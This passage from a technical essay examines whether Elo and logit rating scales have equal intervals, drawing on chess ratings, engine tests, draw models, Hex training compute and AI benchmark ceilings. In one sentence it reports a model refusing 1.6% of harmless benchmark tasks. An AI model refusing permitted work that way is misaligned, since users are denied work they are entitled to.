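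The apparent shape also depended on which players were in the sample. When Sonas kept only games between players rated 2200 or higher, the scores fitted a straight line instead of a curve. He had recommended a straight line in 2002 after studying only top players, but by 2011 he considered limiting the data to them a mistake.

Later results suggest the opposite. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) examines games in which a favourite rated between 2400 and 2799 outrated the opponent by at least 412 points. Favourites scored over 95% in 2010–11, 94.2% in 2016–17 and 92.1% in 2022–23. The shape of the success curve is unlikely to have changed that much in twelve years. Sonas attributes the decline to the many new players who entered the system with ratings that were too low and took points from established players, which spread the ratings too far apart. By 2023, players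 rated 200 points above their opponents were scoring 68%.

Random rating errors can distort a tail test even when the ratings are right on average. Say the estimated gap is six logits, but the true gaps vary around it with a standard deviation of one logit. The average failure rate rises by a factor of about 1.6 if the logistic curve is true and 5.6 if the normal curve is true. The rate rises because pairs whose true gap is smaller than six logits account for most of the failures. A thin normal tail can therefore look much thicker in data pooled from many imperfectly rated players.

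The unit may also vary along the scale. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) fitted logistic curves to White's chance of winning, using 7.67 million games from 2016 to 2023. A 100-point Elo lead corresponded to 0.52 logits when the players' average rating was 2150 and 0.72 when it was 2450. These figures are for the odds of winning outright, so draws affect them. Milvang also had to correct the lower ratings for the distortion that Sonas described, and the correction may have introduced some of the variation. A single value for the whole range worked well enough for simulating tournaments.

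FIDE has long avoided relying on the far end of its table. When it updates ratings, it treats any gap above 400 points as 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92%. A leading grandmaster therefore gains at least 0.8 rating points from every win over a much weaker opponent. In 2011 Sonas saw no good reason for this 400-point rule, because favourites with very large leads scored far above 92%. One reader replied that the rule itself could have stretched the ratings, since strong players gained points whenever they scored above 92%. If so, the rule had partly shaped the ratings Sonas used to test it.

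The rule has changed several times since. In 2022 FIDE limited its use to one game per player per tournament, and in 2024, on Sonas's advice, it removed that limit. For faster games, FIDE's *Change in Rapid & Blitz Rating Regulations* (2024) ended the rating of games with gaps of 600 points or more if either player was above 2600. From 1 October 2025, FIDE dropped the 400-point rule for players rated 2650 and above, about 70 grandmasters. Their expected score now rises to 100% when the gap exceeds 735 points, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's highest-rated players, had just gained nine points from eleven wins over much weaker opponents.

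*Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) reports Sonas's finding that players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 192 out of 199 (96.5%) against opponents rated below 2000 between January 2022 and April 2023. Every gap exceeded 600 points, so the normal curve predicts more than 98.3% and the logistic curve more than 96.9%. The actual score was below both, though the logistic prediction for the smallest gaps is within sampling error of it. Over 13 typical games, a grandmaster would gain about five rating points under the old rule and lose about five under the new one. Sonas thinks a cap of 500 or 600 points would match actual results better.

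Chess results therefore don't establish the shape of the tail. The normal curve fits the older games better and the logistic fits the newer ones better, but errors in the ratings are large enough to explain the difference. A clean test would need solvers whose strength stays fixed, and enough results to measure the gaps between them precisely.

### Consistent rankings without equal intervals

Elo can also fail for reasons unrelated to the curve's tail. In a transitive game, if Ann usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Carla, then Ann usually beats Carla. This gives a consistent ranking, but Elo also requires the logit of Ann beating Carla to equal the logit of Ann beating Ben plus the logit of Ben beating Carla. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that when the logits don't add this way, Elo can even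 get the ranking wrong.

In their counterexample, Ann beats both Ben and Carla 55% of the time, and Ben beats Carla 95% of the time. Ann is the best player, since she is favored against each of the others. But her lead over Ben is 0.20 logits and Ben's lead over Carla is 2.94, so additivity implies that Ann leads Carla by 3.14 logits and beats her 96% of the time rather than 55%.

No set of ratings can fit all three results. If everyone plays everyone equally often, Ben scores 1.40 points per round and Ann scores 1.10, so Elo rates Ben highest. The best-fitting ratings predict that Ben beats Ann 61% of the time, but he wins only 45%.

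Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, v, which they call consistency. The logit of player i beating player j becomes

v_i × v_j × (strength of i − strength of j)

A player with a high v more reliably beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. Because v works much like a slope, the same difference in strength corresponds to a different number of logits for different pairs of players. The researchers hid a fifth of the results in a range of games, many played by machines, and tried to predict them. Averaged over all the games, their method predicted the hidden results better than Elo did. When they generated data that followed Elo exactly, the two methods performed about equally well.

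When results don't add, the fitted intervals also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that in such a game there are always at least two schedules that lead to different long-run ratings. For the three players above, the ratings put Ben 2.94 logits above Carla if Ann and Carla are the only pair that never plays, but put Ben and Carla level if those two are the only pair that never plays.

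The same thing can happen when researchers extend a difficulty scale upward through a chain of solvers. Two chains that use different intermediate solvers may give different distances between the same endpoints, and more data will not remove the difference. Comparing such chains is therefore a useful test of the scale, and each link can stay in the middle range, where success rates are easy to estimate.

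### Lapses and wrong answer keys

Strong solvers sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the problem's difficulty. A person misreads a word, a program reaches its output limit, or the answer key is wrong. If such lapses cause failure on a fraction λ of attempts, then

P(success) = (1 − λ) × P(success without lapses)

A solver with lapse rate λ can't have a success rate above 1 − λ, however far its ability exceeds the difficulty. With a lapse rate of 2%, the observed logit can't exceed ln(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9.

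| True gap | Observed logit, logistic curve | Observed logit, normal curve | Attempts needed to tell the curves apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | over a million |
| 4 | 3.24 | 3.50 | 4,900 |
| 6 | 3.77 | 3.88 | 46,000 |
| 8 | 3.88 | 3.89 | 2,000,000 |

Lapses shrink a step from 6 to 8 logits to about a tenth of a logit or less. At a gap of six logits, they also raise the number of attempts needed to tell a normal curve from a logistic one from 2,500 to 46,000, assuming the researcher knows the lapse rate exactly. A small error in that rate can hide the difference, because a normal curve with a lapse rate of 2.2% predicts the same failure rate at that gap as a logistic curve with a lapse rate of 2.0%.

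Benchmarks can have much lower ceilings than this. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. A solver who answered all 99 questions correctly would disagree with the reference answers on those 16 and score 84%, or 1.65 logits. A model that matched the incorrect reference answers could therefore appear stronger than a perfect one.

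Easy questions need just as much checking. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google benchmark of tasks that are simple for people but that at least one AI model had failed, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote the questions in families of close variants. After removing families that people found too hard, they audited the remaining 251 and discarded 115 for problems such as ambiguity, incorrect answers or variants that changed the task. Another AI model later checked the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% of them as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all attempts. Wrongly marking 0.3% of attempts as failures would limit the observable logit to 5.8.

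People have a much lower ceiling. On the original question from each of the final families, the human testers were right 90.8% of the time, which is 2.3 logits. The questions took them about a minute each, and a reviewer attributed all of their errors to the testers rather than to the questions. Some model failures are also unrelated to difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, although the tasks were harmless, and those refusals alone would limit it to 4.1 logits.

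At the other end of the scale, lucky guesses and faulty checkers produce successes on problems that the solver can't solve. Random guessing on a question with four options succeeds 25% of the time, so the observed logit won't fall much below −1.1 however hard the question is. If a checker wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand, the limit is about −6.9. Researchers can add these limits to the model, but they still can't measure difficulty beyond them.

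### Many attempts at the same problem

Running one model on the same problem thousands of times could measure very small failure rates, but most benchmarks use far fewer attempts and average over problems. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each of 544 questions, in 136 families of four. They compared the chance that a model answers correctly on a single try with the chance that it gets all 16 tries right when it answers each question in a family four times. The top five models averaged 96% to 98% for a single try, but 80.5% to 92.4% for all 16.

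OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If it had that success rate on every question and its attempts were independent, it would get a whole family right on all 16 tries only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its failures were concentrated on a small number of questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Its average of 97.8% corresponds to 3.8 logits, but few individual questions could have been near that value. Across all the models, steady failures and occasional ones each accounted for roughly half of the shortfall on the stricter 16-try test.

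Averages of this kind are poor evidence about the curve's tail. If a solver is five logits above half of the problems and seven above the rest, its average failure rate is 0.38%, which corresponds to 5.6 logits instead of the average gap of 6. A few problems with wrong answer keys would lower the logit estimate much further. To test the curve, a researcher has to estimate each problem's failure rate separately.

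Close variants of a question can't replace repeated attempts at it either. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 in total. The researchers had checked that all four used the same reasoning and had clear answers, but they were not equally difficult for these models.

Human and machine difficulty diverged here too, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and machine accuracy across 19 types of task. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, one of the models' weakest areas. Measuring how far each problem is below the models' ability therefore requires the models' own results.

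Six attempts are too few for that, because a solver that succeeds all six times could still have a failure rate as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The study used 3,264 attempts per model. If a researcher used them all on one question and saw no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 0.09%, and the logistic curve would put the question at least seven logits below the model. Repeated sampling could fill the empty cell in the test with two solvers and two problems. A computer would have to check the answers with an error rate well below 0.1%, because even three grading errors per 1,000 attempts would outnumber the failures that either curve predicts at six logits.

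The same approach applies to problems that a machine almost never solves. If the machine is eight logits below the problem, the logistic curve predicts one success in about 3,000 attempts, and the normal curve predicts one in about 770,000. If 10,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 0.03%. This places the problem at least 8.1 logits above the machine on the logistic curve, but it could be as little as 5.8 units above on the normal curve.

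## Draws and the shrinking of Elo gaps near perfect play

In chess, even a flawless player can only draw against an opponent who makes no losing mistake. As players approach perfect play, more of their games end in draws, and the Elo gaps between them shrink even if one makes far fewer mistakes than the other. This effect, called draw compression, comes from counting a draw as half a win. It doesn't depend on the tails of the success curve, because players who mostly draw each score close to 50%, where the logistic and normal curves agree.

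### From an error rate to an Elo gap

Harvard Gazette's *Breaking chess's rating stalemate* notes that checkers and tic-tac-toe end in a draw when neither side makes a losing error. Game results suggest that chess does too. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, report that top engines of similar strength draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially with more thinking time.

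Let e be the share of games in which a player makes a losing error against a perfect opponent. The opponent wins those games and draws the rest, so the opponent's expected score is

e × 1 + (1 − e) × ½ = (1 + e) / 2

The player scores the remaining (1 − e) / 2. The Elo gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two scores:

Elo gap = 400 × log10((1 + e) / (1 − e))

At 174 Elo points per logit, the same player's log-odds of playing a game without a losing error are 400 × log10((1 − e) / e), where e is the probability of making such an error.

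| Share of games with a losing error | Perfect opponent's score | Elo gap to the perfect opponent | Log-odds of an error-free game, in Elo-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 | 0 |
| 10% | 55% | 35 | 382 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 3.5 | 798 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.35 | 1,200 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate shrinks the remaining Elo gap to perfect play about tenfold, but shifts the log-odds of an error by the equivalent of about 400 Elo points. A player who errs in 10% of games is only 35 points below a perfect player, so all better players must fall within those 35 points.

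Both columns are correct, but an equal difference means something different in each. When e is small, the Elo gap is close to 347 × e, so equal Elo differences represent equal differences in the share of games lost. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 9% is worth 3.5 points, the same as reducing it from 1% to zero. Elo is therefore the right scale for predicting match scores, since both improvements save one game in a hundred. Equal differences in log-odds represent roughly equal ratios of error rates, which makes log-odds the right scale for measuring how much more reliable one player is than another.

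The same split appears when neither player is perfect. Suppose Ann errs in 10% of games and Ben in 1%, their errors are independent, and a game in which both err is a draw. Ben wins 9.9% of the games, Ann wins 0.9%, and they draw 89.2%. Ben scores 54.5%, a lead of 31 Elo points. But if we count only wins and losses, his odds are 11 to 1, a lead of 417 Elo-equivalents. Apart from rounding, that is the difference between their entries in the last column of the table. Carla, who errs in 0.1% of games, would lead Ben by 3.1 Elo points, or by 402 Elo-equivalents without the draws.

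This calculation assumes that a player's error rate is the same against every opponent. In real chess, strong opponents create harder problems, so the error rate also depends on the opponent. If it varies irregularly between opponents, the log-odds of winning against losing won't add up along a chain of players either.

Draws limit Elo gaps even without the assumption about perfect play. If two players draw a share d of their games, the better one scores at most 1 − d/2, so their Elo gap is at most 400 × log10((2 − d) / d). According to the Harvard Gazette, elite grandmasters draw more than 70% of their games, and correspondence players draw about 95%. Two players who draw 70% of their games can be at most 108 points apart, and two who draw 95% at most 17. A player with a 200-point lead must score 76% to keep it. If 95% of the games are draws, that player will lose rating points until the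 lead is 17 points or less.

A small Elo gap is easier to detect when the players draw most of their games. Ben and Carla draw about 99% of theirs, so their match scores vary very little by chance. After about 540 games, Carla's lead of 3.1 Elo points would be twice its standard error. Two players with the same Elo gap who never drew would need about 49,000 games to reach the same precision. The order of players near the top can therefore be quite secure even when the Elo gaps between them are tiny.

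### Ratings that ignore draws

Rating players on wins and losses alone is one way to avoid the compression. The Stockfish project describes a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory with a small Elo difference. The winner's score is 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the odds are 9.5 to 1, which corresponds to 391 points.

The draw-free lead is calculated from very few games. If one of the 79 draws had been a loss, the Elo lead would have fallen from 60 to 56 points, and the draw-free lead from 391 to 321.

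Chess programmers discussed ratings that ignore draws in a forum thread started by Blass (2021), *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws*. Larry Kaufman, of the Komodo chess engine, called these ratings "WILO", for wins and losses, and said that the gaps between them do not shrink when engines get more time. Ed Schröder then left out draws and recalculated the ratings of more than a hundred engines. Komodo gained about 350 points on this list when its developers added a neural network to evaluate positions, and Kaufman remarked that leaving out draws makes progress look more dramatic.

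Stockfish 13 topped Schröder's list, with 1,157 wins and only 46 losses. Its margin of error was 51 points, whereas many engines in the middle of the list had margins below 20. Kaufman pointed out that long games on powerful computers with good openings would leave too few decisive games.

A draw-free rating assumes that draws carry no information about how far apart two players are. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, objects that many draws suggest the players are close. In one example, a player wins 48 games and loses 24. In another, the player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. The score is 48 to 24 both times, but the estimated ratio of strengths is 2 in the first case (a lead of 120 Elo points) and 4 in the second (241 points).

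Edwards would first estimate the players' strengths, counting each draw as half a win, and then estimate how often they draw. If all players meet equally often, this guarantees that they rank in the order of their scores, but it also brings back draw compression.

The objection seems right for a game where draws happen mainly because the players are evenly matched. It is weaker near perfect play, because a draw then mostly means that neither player made a losing error. Ann and Ben drew 89% of their games, even though Ann made ten times as many losing errors as Ben. But someone who wants to know how far apart they will finish in a tournament has no reason to ignore the draws.

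### A model in which strong players draw more

Instead of ignoring draws, a rating system can predict how often they should happen. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, proposes a model that does this. Leaving out the advantage of playing White, it gives each possible result a weight:

player i wins: e^(θ_i)

player j wins: e^(θ_j)

draw: e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁) × (θ_i + θ_j)/2)

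Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and the θs are the players' strengths in logits. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probability of that outcome. The odds of a win against a loss are e^(θ_i − θ_j), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and don't depend on β₀ or β₁. β₀ sets the overall frequency of draws. If β₁ is positive, draws become more common as the players' average strength rises, even if the gap between them stays the same.

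Glickman fitted the model to 24,888 games from the US Open chess tournaments from 2006 to 2019. Letting the draw rate depend on strength clearly improved the fit, lowering the model-comparison criterion from 44,553 to 43,821. Lower is better on this criterion, and a difference of even two or three is meaningful. Glickman reports a draw rate of 23.8% for two evenly matched players of average strength and 48.9% for two players who are each 2 logits stronger, but the second figure appears to be a slip. With the fitted values of −0.471 for β₀ and 0.120 for β₁, the ratio of the draw weight to either player's winning weight is e^(−0.471 + 0.120 × 2), or 0.794, which gives a draw rate of 0.794 / 2.794, or 28.4%. The draw rate still rises with strength, but much more slowly than Glickman reports.

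The effect is far larger in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and may consult engines. The International Correspondence Chess Federation asked Glickman for a new rating system in 2021 because its best players drew so often that their ratings had stagnated. Glickman fitted the model to 392,658 games that 8,976 players completed between January 2016 and March 2022. With the settings that best predicted later games, the model implied a draw rate of 41.6% between two players rated 1500 and 95% between two rated 2500.

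Those settings also stretched the top of the scale, so that many players with federation ratings of 2400 or more would have received ratings above 3000. Officials told Glickman that members were unlikely to accept such numbers. The fitted system also let a player's strength drift by about 80 points every three months, which the officials considered too volatile, and it changed top players' ratings too little after draws. The federation therefore adopted milder settings, with draw rates of 60% at 1500 and 80% at 2500 and a drift of 25 points. These settings kept the top players below 3000.

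The table shows how much the settings matter. For two players 100 points apart on Glickman's scale, it gives the model's predicted score, converted back into an ordinary Elo gap.

| Settings | Draw rate between equals at 1500 | Draw rate between equals at 2500 | Ordinary Elo gap for a 100-point lead near 1500 | Ordinary Elo gap for a 100-point lead near 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | 41.6% | 95% | 58 | 5 |
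| Adopted | 60% | 80% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose one player near 2500 scores 50.7% against another, which corresponds to a 5-point gap on the ordinary Elo scale. The gap is about 100 points under the draw model's best-fitting settings and about 25 under the adopted settings. The score is the same each time, so the spacing at the top depends on the draw model. The federation chose its draw model partly based on how acceptable the resulting ratings would be.

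The adopted version still predicts results well. Of 17,414 games from the end of the data, 5,149 had a winner, and the player the system favored won 85% of those. A federation official quoted in the Harvard Gazette said there had been few complaints since the system came into use in 2023. Good predictions and few complaints don't establish that the intervals are equal, though. The best-fitting settings predicted results better than the adopted ones and produced very different intervals.

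Glickman's model also uses the draw rate as evidence about strength. If one pair of equal players draws 42% of its games and another pair draws 95%, then under the model the second pair must be stronger, even if the two pairs never meet. How much stronger depends on the model's assumption that the logarithm of the draw weight relative to the winning weights rises linearly with the pair's average strength. In correspondence games between players exactly 50 points apart, Glickman found that the log-odds of a draw rose roughly linearly with average rating but seemed to level off slightly at the top. If the true relationship isn't linear there, the model will misplace the strongest players on the scale.

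Taken literally, the model implies that two equally rated players should both gain points when they draw, because draws are more likely between strong players. Glickman considered this undesirable and overrode it, so a draw between equals leaves both ratings unchanged.

### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

The players in these rating systems change from year to year, which makes it hard to separate draw compression from real changes in strength. Chess engines allow a cleaner test because a given version stays the same while researchers change the conditions of play. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish wiki, reports such a test with Stockfish 17 (2024) and Stockfish 14 (2021).

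In the short games, each engine had ten seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and in the long games each had six times as much. They started either from balanced openings or from openings that gave one side a clear advantage. They played every opening twice, swapping colours, so that each had the better side once. Each of the four matches had 35,840 such pairs.

| Openings | Game length | Elo lead of version 17 | Pairs that ended 1–1 | Game-pair Elo |
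|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Short | 108 | 45% | 155 |
| Balanced | Long | 72 | 62% | 205 |
| Unbalanced | Short | 165 | 18% | 185 |
| Unbalanced | Long | 164 | 15% | 221 |

From balanced openings, the Elo lead fell by a third when the engines had more time. From unbalanced openings, it hardly changed.

Unbalanced openings have their own ceiling on Elo gaps, so they do not guarantee equal intervals. If the stronger engine always wins from the better side and always draws from the worse side, it wins every pair by 1½ to ½, which is a 75% score and a lead of 191 Elo points. In the long unbalanced match, 81% of the pairs ended 1½ to ½. Giving the engines more time reduced the share of 1–1 pairs from 18% to 15%, which raised version 17's score, but it also reduced the share of 2–0 wins from 9% to 4%, which lowered it. The two changes almost cancelled, so the steady lead of about 165 points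 was partly a coincidence.

A separate tournament on the same wiki page suggests that the choice of openings matters mainly for the strongest engines. Versions 7 to 15 played very fast games from three sets of openings. Version 8 led version 7 by 96 points with unbalanced openings and by 97 and 87 points with two ordinary sets. Version 15 led version 14 by 74 points with unbalanced openings but by only 50 and 42 points with the ordinary sets. The later gap was therefore about three-quarters as large as the earlier one with unbalanced openings, and about half as large with ordinary ones.

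Computer Chess Index (2026), an independent rating list, also shows gaps shrinking when engines have more time. Version 17 is rated above version 14 by 113 points in short games, 61 in long games and 75 in very long games. The corresponding gaps between version 10, from 2018, and version 18, from 2026, are 424, 305 and 272 points.

### Counting pairs of games

The last column of the table for versions 17 and 14 uses a measure that Stockfish's developers call normalized game-pair Elo. They set aside the pairs that end 1–1 and give a 2–0 result twice the weight of a 1½–½ result:

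game-pair Elo = 100 × log10(W / L)

W = 2 × (pairs won 2–0) + (pairs won 1½–½)

L = 2 × (pairs lost 0–2) + (pairs lost ½–1½)

In the short balanced match, the ratio of wins to losses (W / L) was 36, which gives 155 points. In the long one it was 112, which gives 205. A tenfold increase in W / L adds 100 points on this scale but 400 on the ordinary Elo scale, so the two can't be compared directly.

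Counting game pairs works better than ignoring draws when the openings are unbalanced. If an opening favours White so heavily that White always wins, each engine wins one game in every pair. The game-pair measure ignores these pairs because they show only that the opening was lopsided. A rating that leaves out only draws would count both games and pull the engines towards equality.

Stockfish describes game-pair Elo as nearly independent of the openings. For long games, the two sets of openings gave similar results, 205 and 221. For short games they gave 155 and 185, and a difference of 30 points on this scale means that W / L is twice as large. Game-pair Elo still depends less on the openings than ordinary Elo, which gave 72 and 164 for the long games.

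The measure assumes, much as draw-free ratings do, that a 1–1 pair carries no information about the gap and that equal ratios of W to L represent equal differences. The weight of two for a 2–0 win is a convention. The measure also depends on the rare pairs that the stronger engine loses. In the long balanced match, version 17 lost only 131 of the 35,840 pairs, and if it had lost none, its measured lead would have been infinite.

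The choice of measure can change which of two improvements looks larger. According to the Stockfish release notes, version 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over version 15 and won up to 12 times as many game pairs as it lost. Version 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16 and won up to 4.5 times as many pairs as it lost. The Elo gains are nearly equal, but in log-odds of winning a pair, the earlier gain is about 2.5 logits and the later one 1.5. The comparison is rough because these are the best results from each set of tests, and the conditions may have differed.

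The developers also compared the two engines by giving version 14 more time until it matched version 17. This comparison doesn't depend on any of these scales, because when two engines score equally, the gap between them is zero however one counts draws. Version 14 needed about six times as much time as its opponent in short games and, according to the developers, about 16 times as much in long games.

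The second figure is an extrapolation, because the published tests stop at eight times, where version 17 still led by 46 Elo points from unbalanced openings and by 7 from balanced ones. Extending the trend in game-pair Elo between four and eight times gives 15 to 16.5 times, so the developers' figure is reasonable.

Version 17's lead therefore shrank by a third, stayed the same or grew when the games became six times longer, depending on the measure. The larger handicap doesn't settle which description is right, because extra time may help an engine less once it already has plenty. Version 14 would then need a larger time multiple to make up the same difference in strength.

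### Contests and solve-or-fail problems

This kind of compression can also occur in a game without draws. If the first player always wins with perfect play and two opponents take turns going first, a perfect player wins every game it starts. When it goes second, it wins only if the opponent makes a losing error, which happens in a share e of those games. Its average score is (1 + e) / 2, as in the game with draws, so the Elo gap shrinks in the same way. Ignoring draws wouldn't help because there are none, but counting pairs would, because a player who never errs can still win a pair 2–0.

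Elo gaps shrink near perfect play because the result depends on both players, and both can reach the best result available to them. Once they nearly always do, further improvement by either one hardly changes the score.

A problem that a solver either solves or fails has no opponent who can also play perfectly. If the solver fails a share e of attempts, the log-odds of success are ln((1 − e) / e). They rise by about 2.3 logits with each tenfold cut in e and have no upper limit. The scoring rule therefore does not flatten the top of the scale, although lapses, wrong answer keys or a success curve of the wrong shape still can.

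Turning solve-or-fail results into a contest can bring the compression back. Suppose two language models attempt the same problems, and one fails 1% of them while the other fails 0.1%. A researcher could treat each problem as a game that a model wins if it alone succeeds, with a draw if both succeed or both fail. If the failures are independent, the better model scores 50.45% and leads by 3.1 Elo points, the same as Carla's lead over Ben. If the researcher sets aside the draws, the better model wins about ten times as often as it loses, and the lead is 402 Elo-equivalents, or 2.3 logits. The method without draws is Rasch's comparison of two problems with solvers and problems swapped, so under the Rasch model the difficulty of each problem cancels out.

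## Checking the scale against time, compute, handicaps and bits

Researchers can also measure chess engines, Go players and language models in units other than wins and right answers, such as thinking time, training compute, handicap stones and bits of search effort. If one logit corresponded to the same number of those units everywhere on the scale, that would support reading logits as equal amounts of something outside the statistical model. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because there is no particular reason to treat either the logit or the other unit as the true measure of difficulty. For example, if doubling an engine's thinking time adds fewer Elo points in slow games than in fast ones, the Elo scale may be compressing the gaps or the extra time may help less.

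### Doubling the thinking time

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports a test of this kind that Andreas Strangmüller ran in 2016. The engine Komodo 9.3 played eight matches of 3,000 games, each against a copy of itself with half as much time. In the first match, the copies had 10 and 20 seconds per game, plus a small increment for each move. In the last, they had 1,280 and 2,560 seconds. The final column below gives 400 × log10(wins / losses), which leaves out draws.

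| Seconds per game | Wins for the slower copy | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% | 144 | 355 |
| 20 and 40 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 4.7% | 133 | 376 |
| 40 and 80 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% | 112 | 333 |
| 80 and 160 | 32.7% | 63.0% | 4.3% | 101 | 352 |
| 160 and 320 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% | 93 | 344 |
| 320 and 640 | 25.2% | 70.5% | 4.4% | 73 | 304 |
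| 640 and 1,280 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% | 59 | 253 |
| 1,280 and 2,560 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% | 51 | 254 |

The Elo gain from a doubling fell by 65%. The slower copy's losses stayed between 4% and 6%, so the gain fell mainly because wins turned into draws. With draws left out, a doubling added about 350 points in the first five matches and about 254 in the last two. This 28% drop is more than four times its standard error, so the increase in draws explains much of the decline but probably not all of it. The rest could be because extra time had begun to help Komodo less, or because leaving out draws also distorts the scale.

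Measuring time in doublings is also a choice. The first doubling added 10 seconds to a game and the last added 1,280, so the Elo gain per added second fell by a factor of about 360. Expecting the same Elo gain from each doubling assumes that the logarithm of time is the right scale to check Elo against.

Another engine, Gaviota, gave steadier results. Adam Hair posted its matches in the forum discussion *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, by Muller, Laskos and JayRod. Gaviota searched a fixed number of positions per move against a copy that searched twice as many, at 25 levels from 2,000 positions to 128,000. The Elo gain from a doubling fell from 194 points to 124. With draws excluded, it fell only from 265 to 245 and stayed between 234 and 267 throughout. Over this 64-fold range of search effort, the deeper-searching copy won about four to five games for every loss.

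This is the best evidence from chess that equal gaps in log-odds can match equal steps in an outside quantity. But it covers only one engine playing itself, and Komodo's gain without draws also looked steady until the sixth doubling.

H. G. Muller had suggested in the same discussion that the shrinking Elo gain could be an artefact of draws. Hair agreed, adding that the draw rate depends far more on the average strength of two engines than on the gap between them. A comparison of eleven engines on the computer chess site rebel13.nl in October 2021 fits that explanation. Doubling the time per move from one second to two gained 121 Elo points for Fruit 2.1, rated about 2700 on the site's list, but only 38 for Stockfish 14, rated about 3700. Fruit drew 39% of those games and Stockfish 84%. With draws excluded, the scores and draw rates imply gains of about 224 points for Fruit and 288 for Stockfish.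 Stockfish's larger gain could be chance, since it lost only about 25 games in every 1,000, but the decisive games give no sign that doubling the time helped Stockfish only a third as much as it helped Fruit.

The Stockfish developers' tournament of versions 7 to 15 included a smaller time difference. Each version played once with the normal time and once with a 20% handicap. With unbalanced openings, which limit draws, the handicap was worth between 37 and 41 Elo points for versions 7 to 12. For versions 13, 14 and 15, it was worth 28, 28 and 25 points. If we take this handicap as the unit, a gap of 100 Elo points equals 2.6 units at version 7 and 4.1 at version 15.

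The value stayed flat while the engines improved by about 400 points, then dropped by roughly a third over the next 220. Draw compression could have caused some of the drop, even with these openings. But version 12 was also the first to evaluate positions with a neural network, and an engine that judges positions better may gain less from looking further ahead. The comparison of Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 didn't separate these two explanations either.

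### Training compute in Hex

Hex has no draws, which removes one source of distortion. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks were trained with AlphaZero, in which a network improves by playing itself with the help of a search. Jones saved 2,800 versions of these networks at different stages of training, and each pair of versions for the same board size played 1,024 games. The best versions also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, and Jones set MoHex's rating to zero.

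For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. The fitted line is flat at the level of random play, climbs steadily, and flattens again at zero, the rating of perfect play. On the climb, ten times the compute adds about 500 Elo points, or 2.9 logits, so each additional logit requires about 2.2 times as much compute. On the 9×9 board, the fitted parameters put random play 1,860 points below perfect play, so this rate holds over nearly 11 logits. (Jones writes that the distance between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each step in board size, but the fitted parameters give 270.) The constant rate is partly built into the fit, which assumes a straight climb between two flat sections, whereas individual training runs followed a rough S-shape.

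Jones mentions a toy model that would explain the straight line. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever holds the highest number wins. If the players have n and m units, the first wins with probability

n / (n + m)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with compute in place of strength. The logistic curve follows from the way the contest works. In the toy model, a player's rating is 400 × log10(compute) plus a constant, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points, and a player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time. Jones describes the Hex results as matching this, but at 500 points per tenfold increase, that player would win about 70% of the time. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

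The comparison of training with search is more informative about intervals. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search during play. Whether two agents are equally strong doesn't depend on how the Elo scale is spaced. If the trade-off holds at every level of strength, the logarithms of the two kinds of compute add, as solvers and problems do in additive conjoint measurement. Log compute would then be an interval scale for playing strength in Hex, independent of the Elo formula, and the straight climb would mean that the Elo scale matches it. The evidence covers searches of 1 to 512 positions on one board size.

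The agreement no longer holds near perfect play. More compute can't raise a rating above that level, and compression should begin before it. The first player always wins Hex with perfect play, and Jones's agents took turns going first, so the previous section's formula for games without draws applies. Jones counts an agent at −50 Elo as almost perfect, but by that formula it still makes a losing error in 14% of the games in which it moves first. Cutting that rate to 1.4% would add only about 45 points.

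### Handicap stones in Go

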